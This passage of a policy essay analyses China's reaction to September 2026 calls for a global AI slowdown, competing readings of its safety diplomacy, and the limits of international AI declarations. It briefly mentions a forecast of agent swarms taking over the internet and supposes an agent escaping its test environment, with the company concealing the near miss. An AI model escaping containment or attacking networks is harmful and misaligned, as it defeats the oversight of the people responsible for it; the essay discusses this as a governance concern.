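In September 2026 China also had to respond to a much more ambitious idea, a global slowdown in AI development. Dario Amodei, head of the American developer Anthropic, called for one in an essay published on 12 September. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk called for companies to slow down that weekend.

Amodei wanted China's cooperation, writing that a global slowdown would be impossible without it. But *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) reports that he also warned of "grave danger" if China took the lead, and wanted the United States to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

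Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied two days later. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) quotes him as saying that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" served no one's interest. He asked all parties to promote "open and inclusive" development.

That same day, TC260 published the third edition of its Framework, which warns about self-improving AI and agents that attack networks. Amodei had predicted that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months unless researchers slowed down. TC260 made no such forecast, but it published a milder version of the American warning on the day another Chinese body called that warning fear-mongering.

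The two statements are compatible if the foreign ministry was objecting mainly to the terms of a slowdown. American companies were ahead, and China had less computing power. If every developer slowed down while the chip controls stayed in place, China would have trouble catching up and might fall further behind. A Chinese official could believe everything Amodei wrote about the danger and still reject a slowdown that left China in second place.

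Yet China could also have gained from a slowdown by American companies alone, because Chinese developers would have had time to catch up. Guo did not welcome that possibility or suggest fairer terms for a joint slowdown. Nobody had made him a formal offer, either. Trump played down the calls for a slowdown on 13 September, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins", so Beijing was responding to a company head with whom the US president disagreed.

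### Two readings of China's diplomacy

#### Safety language in the service of influence

On a sceptical reading, China talks about safety abroad mainly to gain influence, especially among developing countries, and to weaken support for American controls. China's diplomats can present their country as the responsible power that shares its technology, and the United States as the one that withholds chips and rejects global rules. Xi's offer of training places for developing countries in his Shanghai speech fits this reading well, as do the aims of the World AI Cooperation Organization. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, describes Beijing as courting the rest of the world with open-source AI while it talks to Washington.

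Safety language also lets China look cooperative abroad without having to change anything at home, as when Xi asks for coordination and Trump rejects global rules.

This reading does not easily explain why documents written mainly for Chinese agencies and developers, such as the Framework, contain similar warnings. It also fits poorly with the September agreement. If China's main aim had been to oppose chip controls, its negotiators would have had good reason to hold out for a concession on chips, but they accepted an incident channel from which the Americans had excluded chips. And if Bessent's account of the military agreement is accurate, Beijing passed up an easy chance to advertise its responsibility.

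#### Accepting the danger but not a rival's terms

A more generous reading is that Chinese leaders take the danger seriously but will not let the United States decide what to do about it. On this reading, they would prefer to work through the United Nations, where American companies do not set the agenda, and would deal with Washington only as an equal. Xinhua reported that on 28 September Guo Jiakun supported a central role for the UN and said China was ready to continue its AI dialogue with the United States. He said this two weeks after his remark about fear-mongering, which suggests that he was not objecting to discussing the risks.

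Xi's 2024 promise to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control also fits this pattern. He made it to President Biden, whose government was restricting China's access to chips, and it limited both countries equally.

China's domestic rules are the main reason to doubt that its government objects only to American terms. A government with only that objection could still, on its own, require Chinese companies to test their models for knowledge of biological weapons or report a model that had escaped its test environment. China could also offer the United States a fair slowdown, for example one with equal limits and inspections, but Guo's reply contained no such offer. These gaps are easier to explain if leaders also want fast growth, or if they think the worst dangers are still some way off.

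The sceptical reading, that China mainly wants influence, fits the multilateral texts better, because they mix safety with access to technology and require almost nothing of China. The generous reading, that it wants protection from accidents, fits the nuclear promise and the incident channel better, because in both China accepted limited arrangements with a rival. The same government can want both, and the ministries involved may not want them equally. If China used the new channel to report a serious failure in one of its own models, it would be much harder to argue that influence is the main purpose, because the report would embarrass a Chinese company and help an American competitor.

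### Whom the texts bind

None of these declarations creates a duty for a Chinese company. The CAC cannot fine a developer for ignoring the Bletchley Declaration, nor can a court find a developer in breach of the Action Plan. Even the ratified agreement on the World AI Cooperation Organization binds only the state. The legislature, the State Council or a ministry would have to write a domestic rule before any of these promises bound developers.

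The incident channel is likewise a procedure between governments, so they can use it to share only what they know. Suppose an agent at a Chinese laboratory escapes from its test environment and an engineer stops it before it reaches an outside network. The project's head should tell the company's ethics committee, but the regulator might never find out, because the company could keep a near miss like this to itself. Beijing would then be unable to tell Washington about it. If the agent had broken into someone else's network, general cybersecurity rules could have required the company to report it.
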